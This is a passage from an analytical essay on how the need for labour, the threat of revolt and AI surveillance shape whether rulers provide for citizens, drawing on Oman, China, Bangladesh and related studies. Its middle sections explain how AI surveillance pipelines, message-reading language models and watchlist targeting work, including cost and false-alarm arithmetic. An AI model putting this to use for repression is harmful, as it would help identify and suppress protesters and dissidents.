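Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison is a little unfair because Equatorial Guinea began large-scale oil production only in the 1990s, about 30 years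 after Oman. Even so, a small group around its president took most of the money, and most people remained very poor.

When Oman first earned oil income, Sultan Said refused to spend it on his people. In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling would encourage rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people", he told British diplomats. By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country, and the rebels' main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew.

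In 1970 a second rebel group attacked the army in the north. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father with British support, and within days he ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Eibl and Hertog reconstruct these decisions from British diplomatic records, which show that both Qaboos and the British believed development was necessary to prevent a revolution.

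One country under strong British influence cannot establish a general rule, so Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They identified mass movements that seriously threatened the existing system, and separated those that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to break away from it. They compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of unthreatened ones that had followed a similar course before the threat arose.

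In oil-rich countries where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than the comparison implied. Access to health care and education also became more equal, although the results for primary schooling were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, which may not have been able to afford both soldiers and schools. They also found no consistent improvement where the rebels were separatists, who want to govern themselves and are harder to win over with public services.

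Such movements do not arise at random, and few oil-rich countries faced one. The result holds for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for the mixed group of religious and far-right ones. It also disappears when Eibl and Hertog replace oil income with income from other minerals or foreign aid, perhaps because those sums are much smaller. They did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil.

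Still, this is the best available evidence on step 3, and it suggests that fear of revolt can make rulers provide for people whose work brings in little money. It also suggests that rulers can pay and repress at the same time, whereas in the formal model of concessions elites do one or the other. Repression increased after these threats in every group of countries, and in 1975 Qaboos was still spending 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security.

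Oman also kept its schools and hospitals open after the army defeated the rebels in 1976, so rulers do not always stop paying when the danger passes. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Qaboos still had to worry about this in 2011, when protests spread through the Arab world and reached Oman, and he promised 50,000 new government jobs. A government that could prevent people from rallying would have less reason to keep paying.

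In the Gulf monarchies, how well the state treats people also seems to depend more on citizenship and the ability to cause political trouble than on economic usefulness. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do almost all the work in private companies. Citizens are much less important to production, yet they receive well-paid government jobs, free health care and housing support. Migrants are not entitled to most of these benefits, and the state can deport them if they protest.

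### Norway and countries that were already democratic

Oil did not make Norway less democratic. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service when companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969. It put much of the income into a public investment fund, now worth more than $300,000 per person, and kept a generous welfare state.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier democracy protects other countries in the same way. They studied 12 developing countries, so Norway is not included. They focused mainly on the peak of oil discoveries, the year after which a country starts finding less new oil, rather than the year of its first discovery. They expected rulers to tighten their hold on what was left once discoveries slowed.

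They compared each country's democracy score with that of a weighted mix of other countries that had matched it before the peak. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison, and on average the scores were 8% lower. India and Colombia, the only two with high scores beforehand, showed no significant change.

Two countries are too few to show that democracy offers reliable protection. Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. Bulgaria makes up more than a third of the comparison for Viet Nam, but communist rule ended in Bulgaria around 1990, so the method treats the Vietnamese communist party's survival in power as an effect of oil. However, Masi and Ricciuti cite a broader 2011 study by Tsui, which found that larger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in autocracies but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic. Together with Norway's case, that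 is reasonable evidence that established democracies can stay democratic after finding oil.

It is weaker evidence that they could survive the end of work. Much of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from an economy in which people work. Workers there can still strike, and the state still profits from educating their children. An economy run by AI would remove these pressures while leaving the vote in place, and neither Norway nor India has experienced that.

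### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Rich democracies provide for many people whose labour they do not need. Public pensions alone cost about 8% of GDP in the average OECD country. In the United States, poverty among people over 65 fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in recent years, largely because of Social Security, the public pension. Most pensioners will never work again, so pensions, unlike spending on children, cannot easily be explained as an investment in future workers.

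One explanation is that pensioners vote. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. Another explanation is that pensions are a bargain between generations, in which workers pay for today's pensioners because they expect the same support later. If three workers earn the same wage and each pays 10% of it to support one pensioner, the pensioner receives 30% of that wage. The bargain would fail if wages disappeared, because workers could no longer pay.

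American benefits suggest that a work record matters even after people stop working. In 2026 the average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month from Social Security, which people earn by working. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled whether or not they ever worked, pays a single person a federal benefit of at most $994 a month. Both groups can vote, and few people in either have jobs. However, there are far more retired workers, so the difference might reflect their votes as well as their past contributions.

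Children cannot vote and have not yet contributed to the economy. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased payments to families with children, including those with no earnings, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on a measure that counts benefits. It rose to 12.4% in 2022 after Congress let the increase lapse, although other pandemic aid had ended too. Senator Joe Manchin, whose support the Democrats needed to extend the payments, wanted to require parents to work to receive them.

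Other countries rely less on contributions. New Zealand pays a public pension to nearly everyone over 65 who has lived there long enough, including people who never had a job. A state can therefore separate pensions from work, but the taxpayers who fund these pensions still expect to grow old themselves. Voters also support people who have been disabled from birth, though anyone might have a disabled child or become disabled. It is hard to find a large group that taxpayers support generously even though they have no prospect of joining it.

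People made redundant by AI might get more sympathy than the unemployed do now. Wim van Oorschot's *Making the difference in social Europe* (2006) found in survey data that people across Europe considered the elderly most deserving of help, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. People judge this partly by whether someone could have avoided needing help. Many suspect that the unemployed could find a job if they tried, but that would be hard to believe once machines did nearly all the work.

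Unlike pensioners, who need the consent of the working voters who outnumber them, people without jobs would be a majority and could vote to tax the owners of AI without anybody else's agreement. Votes might then count for more than they do today, as long as the owners obeyed the result. The owners would have much less reason than today's workers to see the payments as a fair bargain, since they would not expect to need them. Existing welfare states show that people can keep generous support without working, but in all of them most working-age adults have jobs and pay much of the cost.

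### Why the vote and the welfare state expanded

The history of women's suffrage can help to separate the power of votes from the value of labour. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) used the fact that American states gave women the vote at different times. Soon after each state did so, local spending on public health rose sharply and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%. Few married women had paid jobs then, so their new influence did not come from a change in the market value of their work. The separation is incomplete, however, because most of them lived in households that depended on a man's wages, and the children whose lives the spending saved would grow up to work.

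In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory that those with power gave others the vote because they feared revolution. Counting unrest at home could mislead, because governments may extend the vote before unrest breaks out, or people may protest because they expect reform. So they looked at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. They found that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events, and found less support for the idea that economic development was the cause. The result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account well, but a revolution next door could also have spread democratic ideas that persuaded some of the elite.

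Fear also seems to have encouraged welfare. Eibl and Hertog cite two studies in which threats from the left led European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War. In the best-known early example, Otto von Bismarck's Germany banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced health, accident and old-age insurance between 1883 and 1889, partly to win workers away from socialism. Like Qaboos, Bismarck combined repression with benefits. But industrial workers were essential to the German economy and could strike, so they may have been threatening partly because their labour was needed.

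Mass armies are another explanation, close to Harari's claim that states looked after people because they needed soldiers. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2016) compared income and inheritance taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. Governments taxed the rich most heavily during and after wars that needed mass armies, and giving more people the vote had much less effect. The top rate of US income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that people thought it fair for the rich to pay more when the state made ordinary men risk their lives while the rich stayed at home and profited from the war.

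This is troubling for people who lose their jobs to AI, because they could not claim compensation for a sacrifice they were never asked to make. Scheve and Stasavage argue that modern weapons have made mass armies less useful and so weakened the case for high taxes on the rich. But their evidence concerns tax rates more than welfare. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011, and none dismantled its welfare state. Public social spending in the average OECD country rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 20% in 2019, partly because populations aged. Programmes that states created when they needed soldiers can evidently outlast that need by decades, at least while voters defend them.

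### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

In *The Perils of the Petro-State*, Karl calls the development of oil states unsustainable because it relies on a resource that can run out. Drago and Laine point out that AI income would not run out in that way. It could still fall if competition drove down prices or another country built better systems.

Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners. Their rulers can therefore ignore whether their own people can afford to buy anything, but are exposed to sanctions and falling world prices. A government with advanced AI could use much of the AI's output at home, for its army or for more data centres, so it might depend less on outsiders.

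The comparison with oil states also leaves out most of the world. Only a few countries have leading AI companies or large numbers of data centres. If AI took over paid work everywhere, other countries could lose their income from labour without gaining any from AI. Their rulers might then be unable to afford public services, even if they wanted to provide them to prevent unrest. These countries would resemble the oil-poor countries in Eibl and Hertog's study, where threats to the government brought no consistent improvement in health or schooling.

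Finally, even the richest oil states need workers and soldiers. Workers can strike, as Venezuela's did. Oman's campaign in Dhofar depended on thousands of Omani, British and Iranian troops, any of whom could have refused to fight.

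## AI surveillance and its measured effect on unrest

If rulers provide for people mainly because they fear revolt, as the evidence from Oman suggests, a technology that prevents revolt could lead them to stop. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly in China. They find that facial recognition makes protests less frequent but does not eliminate them, and that digital surveillance slowed the growth of welfare spending, though spending did not fall. All of this evidence comes from places where most adults could still find work.

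### How the systems work

AI surveillance begins with collecting data. Cameras film streets, phones transmit their location, banks and ticket offices record purchases, and websites store what people post. Software then identifies the person in each record, for example by matching a face or an ID number to a database. It combines each person's records, such as camera footage, phone locations and train ticket purchases, into a single file. A set of rules or a statistical model flags the files that look suspicious, and an official or another program responds.

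China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that the central government approved in 2001, went through all these stages before it made much use of AI. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), local police have a database of every resident's photo, address and household, and a list of people they consider a threat to stability. Terminals scan ID cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The list includes petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. If a petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

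AI's main contribution to surveillance in the 2010s was recognising people and events in images. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites a Chinese police newspaper on a system in Hangzhou that matched a man in the street to a wanted fugitive. Officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2023 a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered software to detect illegal parking, street vendors and gathering crowds. When it detects a crowd, the software only raises an alarm, and people must decide how to respond.

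### Labour costs and language models

Before computers, watching a population took many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million. At the same rate, China today would need nearly 8 million full-time secret police. Xu adds that surveillance by informers damages trust and economic growth and creates a large bureaucracy whose members may threaten the ruler.

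Cameras reduce the number of people needed on the street, but someone has to watch the video. Tokson (2025) points out in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that AI lets a police department monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of footage.

Reading messages stayed expensive for longer. Keyword filters are cheap, but they miss sarcasm and code words and flag many harmless messages. Suppose a million people each send 40 ten-word messages a day, for a total of 400 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 3,300 people. If a language model cost $0.20 per million words, it could read the same messages for $80 a day. These numbers are invented, but even at a hundred times that price, the cost would be only $8,000 a day. The government would also need access to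 the messages, which encryption can prevent unless the government controls the app or the phone.

Language models can also summarise long case files and compare what someone writes today with what they wrote a year ago. Ryan and colleagues found that many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had connected their systems to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, often to assess risks, dispatch officers or analyse data. The state is funding models that can monitor text, video and audio in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies have little commercial reason to build good ones.

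Such announcements are better evidence of what police want than of whether the technology works. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in these surveillance networks is at a fairly early stage. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still rely on people for political and cultural judgement, though better models will probably reduce that need.

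### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. An average Chinese county has about 500,000 residents. Suppose 50 of them are planning a protest, and a system flags 90% of the planners and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 45 planners and about 5,000 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged is a planner. For half of them to be planners, the system could flag only about one in 11,000 of the other residents.

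Police can get better results by searching a smaller group. If 40 of the 50 planners are already on a watchlist of 2,000 people, the same system applied to the list will flag 36 planners and about 20 others. It will miss the ten who are not on the list, which could matter a great deal after mass job losses, because many of the angriest people might never have protested before.

False alarms are a serious problem for a government that has to justify arrests in court, but less so for one that is content to frighten innocent people, since it can send 5,000 threatening text messages for almost nothing. Visits cost more. An officer making ten a day would need about 500 days to visit everyone the system flagged in the first example, and the visits might make enemies of people who had no plans to protest.

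### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the most detailed study of whether these systems reduce unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, threats and public demands for material aid or new policies. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts for police purchases from facial-recognition companies.

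Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places where police have the most AI might also have the most unrest, even if the AI reduces it.

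Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects unrest but is not affected by police purchases. Rain can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that leads them to protest. The researchers predicted each prefecture's unrest from its weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether the prediction held less well where police had already bought more AI.

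Where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, weather that favors unrest caused about a quarter fewer extra incidents (for example, six instead of eight). Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect some cities being better run and quicker to adopt new technology.

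Although the weather is random, police choose how much AI to buy, and those who buy more may also recruit more informers or threaten more activists. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion did not explain the result, but they could not test every other explanation. The estimate of a quarter is also fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

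The study also provides some evidence that surveillance saves labour. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new hires had desk jobs. In the formal model of concessions, this would lower the cost of repression. The purchases also improved the technology. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had released about 49% more software two years later and were three times as likely to start exporting.

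Newer research with different data supports the distinction between cameras and facial recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially if they also had many cameras. This is only a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that recognition lets police identify organisers from footage and visit them before the next protest.

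*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) compared cameras with the neighbourhood agents whom Chinese local governments pay to patrol, visit households and settle complaints. More cameras and more agents were both associated with fewer protests, but only more agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Agents, unlike cameras, can promise help or threaten punishment. Guo counted cameras and did not measure facial recognition, so the findings do not contradict the other two studies.

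All three studies cover mostly local protests, in a country where incomes were rising. Mass joblessness could give people in every city the same grievance at the same time. Arresting a few organisers might then achieve much less, because many others could take their place. Nobody has measured the effect of surveillance under those conditions.

### Whether surveillance replaces welfare

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers stop paying people off when repression becomes cheap. Xu's study most directly tests whether surveillance has this effect. Xu distinguishes radicals, who would organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. A dictator who cannot tell them apart has to spend money on services for everyone to keep the moderates from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing those services.

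Xu first examined Chinese counties' spending from 1994 to 2007. About 40 of some 320 prefectures appear to have finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and Xu compared spending in their counties with spending in other counties, before and after. Security spending rose by 11.6% more in the counties with surveillance. A second method, which accounts for earlier spending, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits.

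For every 100 yuan of extra security spending, counties with surveillance spent about 107 yuan less on welfare and 34 yuan less on agriculture than expected from the comparison with other counties. Both budgets still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Surveillance had no clear effect on education spending. The shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the extra security spending, so policing costs cannot explain all of it.

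Xu then studied a later phase, which put camera systems into 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The number of political prisoners taken each year rose by about 0.1 per county, a large increase given that the average was 0.13. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The pilot counties also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no fewer places in welfare homes and no fewer pupils in school.

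This is reasonable evidence that surveillance can partly replace co-optation, but the effect on welfare is less certain than the effect on repression. The spending figures cover only two years after the first phase ended. Xu identified the early finishers from a list of police bureaus the ministry had praised for excellent work, and places with excellent police may differ in other ways. Xu also used harvests to measure government support for farming, but harvests could also shrink because cities expanded onto farmland.

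It is also unclear how well the results apply to a government rich from AI. The first phase relied on databases and ID checks, so modern systems might have a larger effect. But Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large resource incomes, because dictatorships with them can more easily buy support. A government with huge AI income might be more like Oman's, which spent heavily on both schools and soldiers.

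### Fear and self-censorship

Surveillance can prevent dissent without arrests if people are afraid to say what they think. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested this with an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Before answering political questions, one group read that the government might be able to see what they did online. A second group read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither message.

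The reminder of surveillance made people 3.3 percentage points more likely to avoid sensitive questions. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 among others, perhaps because the first group knew better which opinions were dangerous. The promise of privacy made no detectable difference. These effects are small, but they come from one reminder in a country where many people already expect the government to be watching, so the total effect of surveillance could be much larger.

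In later work on China, Xu (2022) found that both digital surveillance and human informers discouraged political participation. The evidence came from an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread with less resistance, because people hardly notice it.

Guo found strong public support for surveillance in China, and an official message about caring for children and the elderly raised it by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Many people did not think the system would ever target them, and 46% said they had no interest in petitions or protests. That support might not last if they lost their jobs and had a reason to protest. Fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the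 effect fades as they get used to it and revise their view of the risk.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

China has the most extensive AI surveillance systems. Pudong's "City Brain", which opened in 2018, had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish collection, and shares video with the police, so the same equipment serves both city management and political control. Beraja and colleagues cite a 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province that required a facial-recognition system able to cover at least 30 million people.

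Moscow police reportedly use facial recognition to find and arrest people who may be on their way to a protest (Privacy International, *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*). In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems from six countries, including Moscow's Sfera. They found some of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These weaknesses included police access to records that other agencies had collected for different purposes, and human reviewers who did not properly check the results.

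The American immigration agency ICE illustrates the first weakness. Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that ICE agents scan people's faces with a phone app and use software from Palantir to decide where to carry out raids. The software draws on the records of 79 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. ICE has also bought tools that track phones without a warrant, using location data from advertising companies. A user can draw a circle around a protest on a map and see where the phones go afterwards. Karpa says that ICE uses location data to track protesters, but the article only summarises other people's reporting.

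The use of Medicaid records matters for people who might one day live on public payments. A government has to know who they are, where they live and how to pay them, and it could use the same records to find them or stop their payments. Such records now cover only part of the population, but they would cover nearly everyone if most adults depended on the state for an income.

American police forces also have AI surveillance systems. Tokson reports that New York and Chicago have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI-equipped cameras, and that facial recognition has already led to wrongful arrests. In Karpa's 2022 survey of 1,000 Americans, 41% approved of a surveillance system even when told it could identify people at unauthorised protests. Support was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60.

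There is no sign that any of these governments built its system to control people who lost their jobs to automation. ICE's main purpose is immigration enforcement, and the reported arrests in Moscow concern political protest. China comes closest to targeting economic unrest. Many Chinese protests are about unpaid wages or lost land, and Guo found that some neighbourhood agents are specifically assigned to monitor migrant workers. But Chinese local governments seem to spend more on digital surveillance when protests are frequent or violent, regardless of what the protesters want. Police could use a system built for unrest in general against the unemployed with little change.

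### Protests under heavy surveillance

In late November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. China's surveillance, among the heaviest in the world, did not prevent these "White Paper" protests, but it helped the police afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that officers visited protesters at home and warned them not to protest again, including some who had covered their faces and had no contact with police on the day. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests were probably not the only reason.

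Kazakhstan's protests of January 2022 are a closer parallel to the useless-class scenario, because they began over the price of fuel and grew into mass protests against corruption and inequality. The government already required people to register their SIM cards with an ID, and in 2019 it had briefly made them install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic. These measures did not stop the protests. The government survived, but it needed soldiers to regain control. Hundreds of people died and thousands were arrested.

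Rulers also depend on local officials to report honestly and act on what the system finds. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on China's grid workers, who each monitor a group of households. Some neglect tedious or risky work, and until recently the government could not easily check whether they had patrolled or reported truthfully. Many cities now track them by GPS and make them upload live photos. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang found that protests fell in cities that monitored their grid workers this way. The finding suggests that unreliable workers had made the system less effective, and that technology can partly correct this.

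Many of the neighbourhoods Guo studied give each agent ten points a month. An agent loses one point for failing to keep patrol records, and between two and five for letting a complaint turn into collective action. This gives agents a reason to settle complaints early, but also to hide them from superiors. GPS can show that an agent visited a house, but not whether the agent reported what the people inside said.

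A government that buys Chinese equipment does not get this network of agents with it. Beraja's *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* shows that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import AI from China. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), the equipment is likely to make these governments' surveillance much better, but not as good as China's, which also depends on the Communist Party's organisation.

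Fear also makes people hide the opinions that surveillance is supposed to discover. In Karpa's experiment, the people who knew most about politics became the most cautious, and some of them might be the most likely to lead a protest. A ruler who mistakes silence for contentment may offer too little to prevent a revolt. Xu accepts that repression can leave rulers less informed in this way, but argues that they can limit the damage by hiding the repression. Language models might also find signs of anger that people did not mean to reveal, though they would be wrong about many of them.

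Citizens can use some of the same technology. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) notes that people use digital tools to organise protests and record the police. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, an activist demonstrated software that could identify masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. This threatened the officers' anonymity, but protesters could not prosecute or imprison anyone they identified. President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power, largely because most of the police and army continued to obey him.

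## Automated policing and the need for human enforcers

A government with good surveillance can identify whom to arrest, but it still needs people to arrest them. Police officers and soldiers can therefore hinder repression by refusing orders, and governments have fallen within days when enough of them did. If machines could replace them, people without jobs would lose a protection they have even when nobody needs their labour. So far, governments use machines mostly to watch, warn and fine people, and still need humans to make arrests, guard prisoners and clear streets.

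### Why repression takes many people

Protesters can greatly outnumber the police. Suppose a country of 50 million has three police officers for every 1,000 people, or 150,000 in all, and a third of them are on duty at any time. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) reports in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that since 2010 the average nonviolent campaign to remove a government or win independence has drawn 1.3% of the population at its peak. In this country, that would be 650,000 people, or 13 for each officer on duty. The police could not arrest them all, so they would have to rely on fear, which works only while people expect officers to carry out their threats.

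Officers and soldiers also have to guess what their colleagues will do. A soldier who is alone in refusing to shoot risks prison or death, but if most of the unit refuses, commanders can hardly punish everyone. A force can therefore seem loyal for years and then stop obeying almost overnight. In Petrograd in 1917, troops fired on crowds on a Sunday. By Monday evening much of the garrison had joined the revolution, and the tsar abdicated that week.

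Refusal does not always save protesters, because rulers can look for more obedient troops. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, and other officers led his troops into the city. Rulers can also use foreign troops. In August 2026, young soldiers in Niger's capital fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for about a day before the loyalists defeated them with the help of Russian troops, as Asadu (2026) reported in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*. A ruler with outside forces depends less on the country's own soldiers, whether they mutiny, as in Niger, or refuse to fire on protesters.

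### Bangladesh in 2024

The fall of Sheikh Hasina, prime minister of Bangladesh, is unusually well documented. The main source, the UN human rights office's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), draws on more than 230 interviews with victims and witnesses and 36 with officials. The protests that led to her fall began after a court reserved 30% of public service jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence. Young people badly wanted those jobs because so many of them were unemployed.

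Police and paramilitary forces shot at protesters from mid-July. When that failed to stop the protests, the government imposed a curfew on 20 July and sent in the army. The intelligence services used surveillance to help the police make mass arrests, and the government shut down the internet at chosen times. The protests died down in late July but resumed in early August with the single demand that Hasina resign. OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died, most of them shot with weapons that the security forces commonly use.

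On 3 August, junior officers told the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot at protesters. Accounts of the following night differ. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that the general and his commanders decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and that he then informed Hasina's office. According to OHCHR, the general and other security chiefs assured her that evening that they could hold the capital, and late the next morning he told her that the army could not keep protesters from her residence.

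The outcome is the same in both accounts. On 5 August hundreds of thousands of people marched into central Dhaka. The police kept shooting, but the army and the border guards mostly let the marchers through. Hasina left by helicopter at about 2 p.m.

The police never collectively refused orders, and surveillance had led to thousands of arrests. Hasina fell because the army, the only force that might still have held the city, refused to do so. Conscience was probably not the only reason. Retired officers told Paul and colleagues that the size of the protests and the number of deaths had made it untenable to support her at all costs, and a general who expects a government to fall has selfish reasons to abandon it. Machines in place of those soldiers would have had neither conscience nor self-interest as a reason to refuse.

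### What the data on campaigns show

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that defections matter in general. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people, that governments find it harder to justify shooting participants, and that soldiers are more willing to side with people who are not trying to kill them.

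They counted a defection only when large parts of the security forces stopped carrying out orders, not when individuals deserted. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success rather than failure were about 46 times as high when this happened. If, without defections, one campaign succeeded for every ten that failed, then with defections about 46 would succeed for every ten that failed. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. It also doesn't show whether the defections came before or after a campaign began to win, and soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing.

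Two other results fit the theory less well. Nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to produce defections by security forces. Such defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and the rest succeeded without them. In many of the revolutions of 1989, for example, civilian officials may have changed sides when the security forces did not.

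Later researchers have criticised the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book based on this research. The book's table marked the advantage of nonviolence as statistically significant in all eight, but nonviolence on its own was significant in only five. Chenoweth and Stephan noted in a footnote that they had tested nonviolence jointly with the number of participants in the other three. Dworschak also found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the data would, on average, overturn the main findings.

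Such failures are probably missing, because a peaceful movement that the police crush early may never be recorded, whereas a failed armed revolt often is. Dworschak cites Lehoucq's review of South America, which found 13 missing campaigns. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth has replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, go further and say that some results were misreported. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective, though they do not claim that peaceful protest backfires.

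This criticism weakens the claim about defections much less. Obedient police probably put down the failed movements missing from the data, and including those movements would strengthen the link between defection and success.

Defections may be becoming a weaker check on governments even without robots. By Chenoweth's count, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from as high as 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower category, have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements for becoming smaller and relying too much on demonstrations instead of strikes. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists another possible reason, that governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting.

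### Noah Smith's argument about guns and robots

Noah Smith argues that ordinary people owe their political weight to the gun. He made the argument in a 2014 blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, which Quartz published as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. In 1400, he writes, a mounted nobleman who had trained all his life ruled the battlefield. Later, a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot him off his horse. From then on, in Smith's view, winning wars depended on motivating large numbers of people, so rulers, even Stalin and Mao, needed their support.

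Smith expects this to end when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale. A few people could then do whatever they liked to everyone else, and public opinion would no longer threaten them. The usual remedy for mass unemployment is to tax the rich and pay the poor, but he argues that owners with robot armies could refuse to pay. He writes that people worry the richest 1% will stop needing the other 99%, but "what's really scary is when they don't fear the 99% either". His worst case resembles Frase's, except that the poor starve outside guarded farms and mines instead of being killed.

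Smith could be wrong about the history of guns but right about robots, so the two halves of this argument need to be judged separately.

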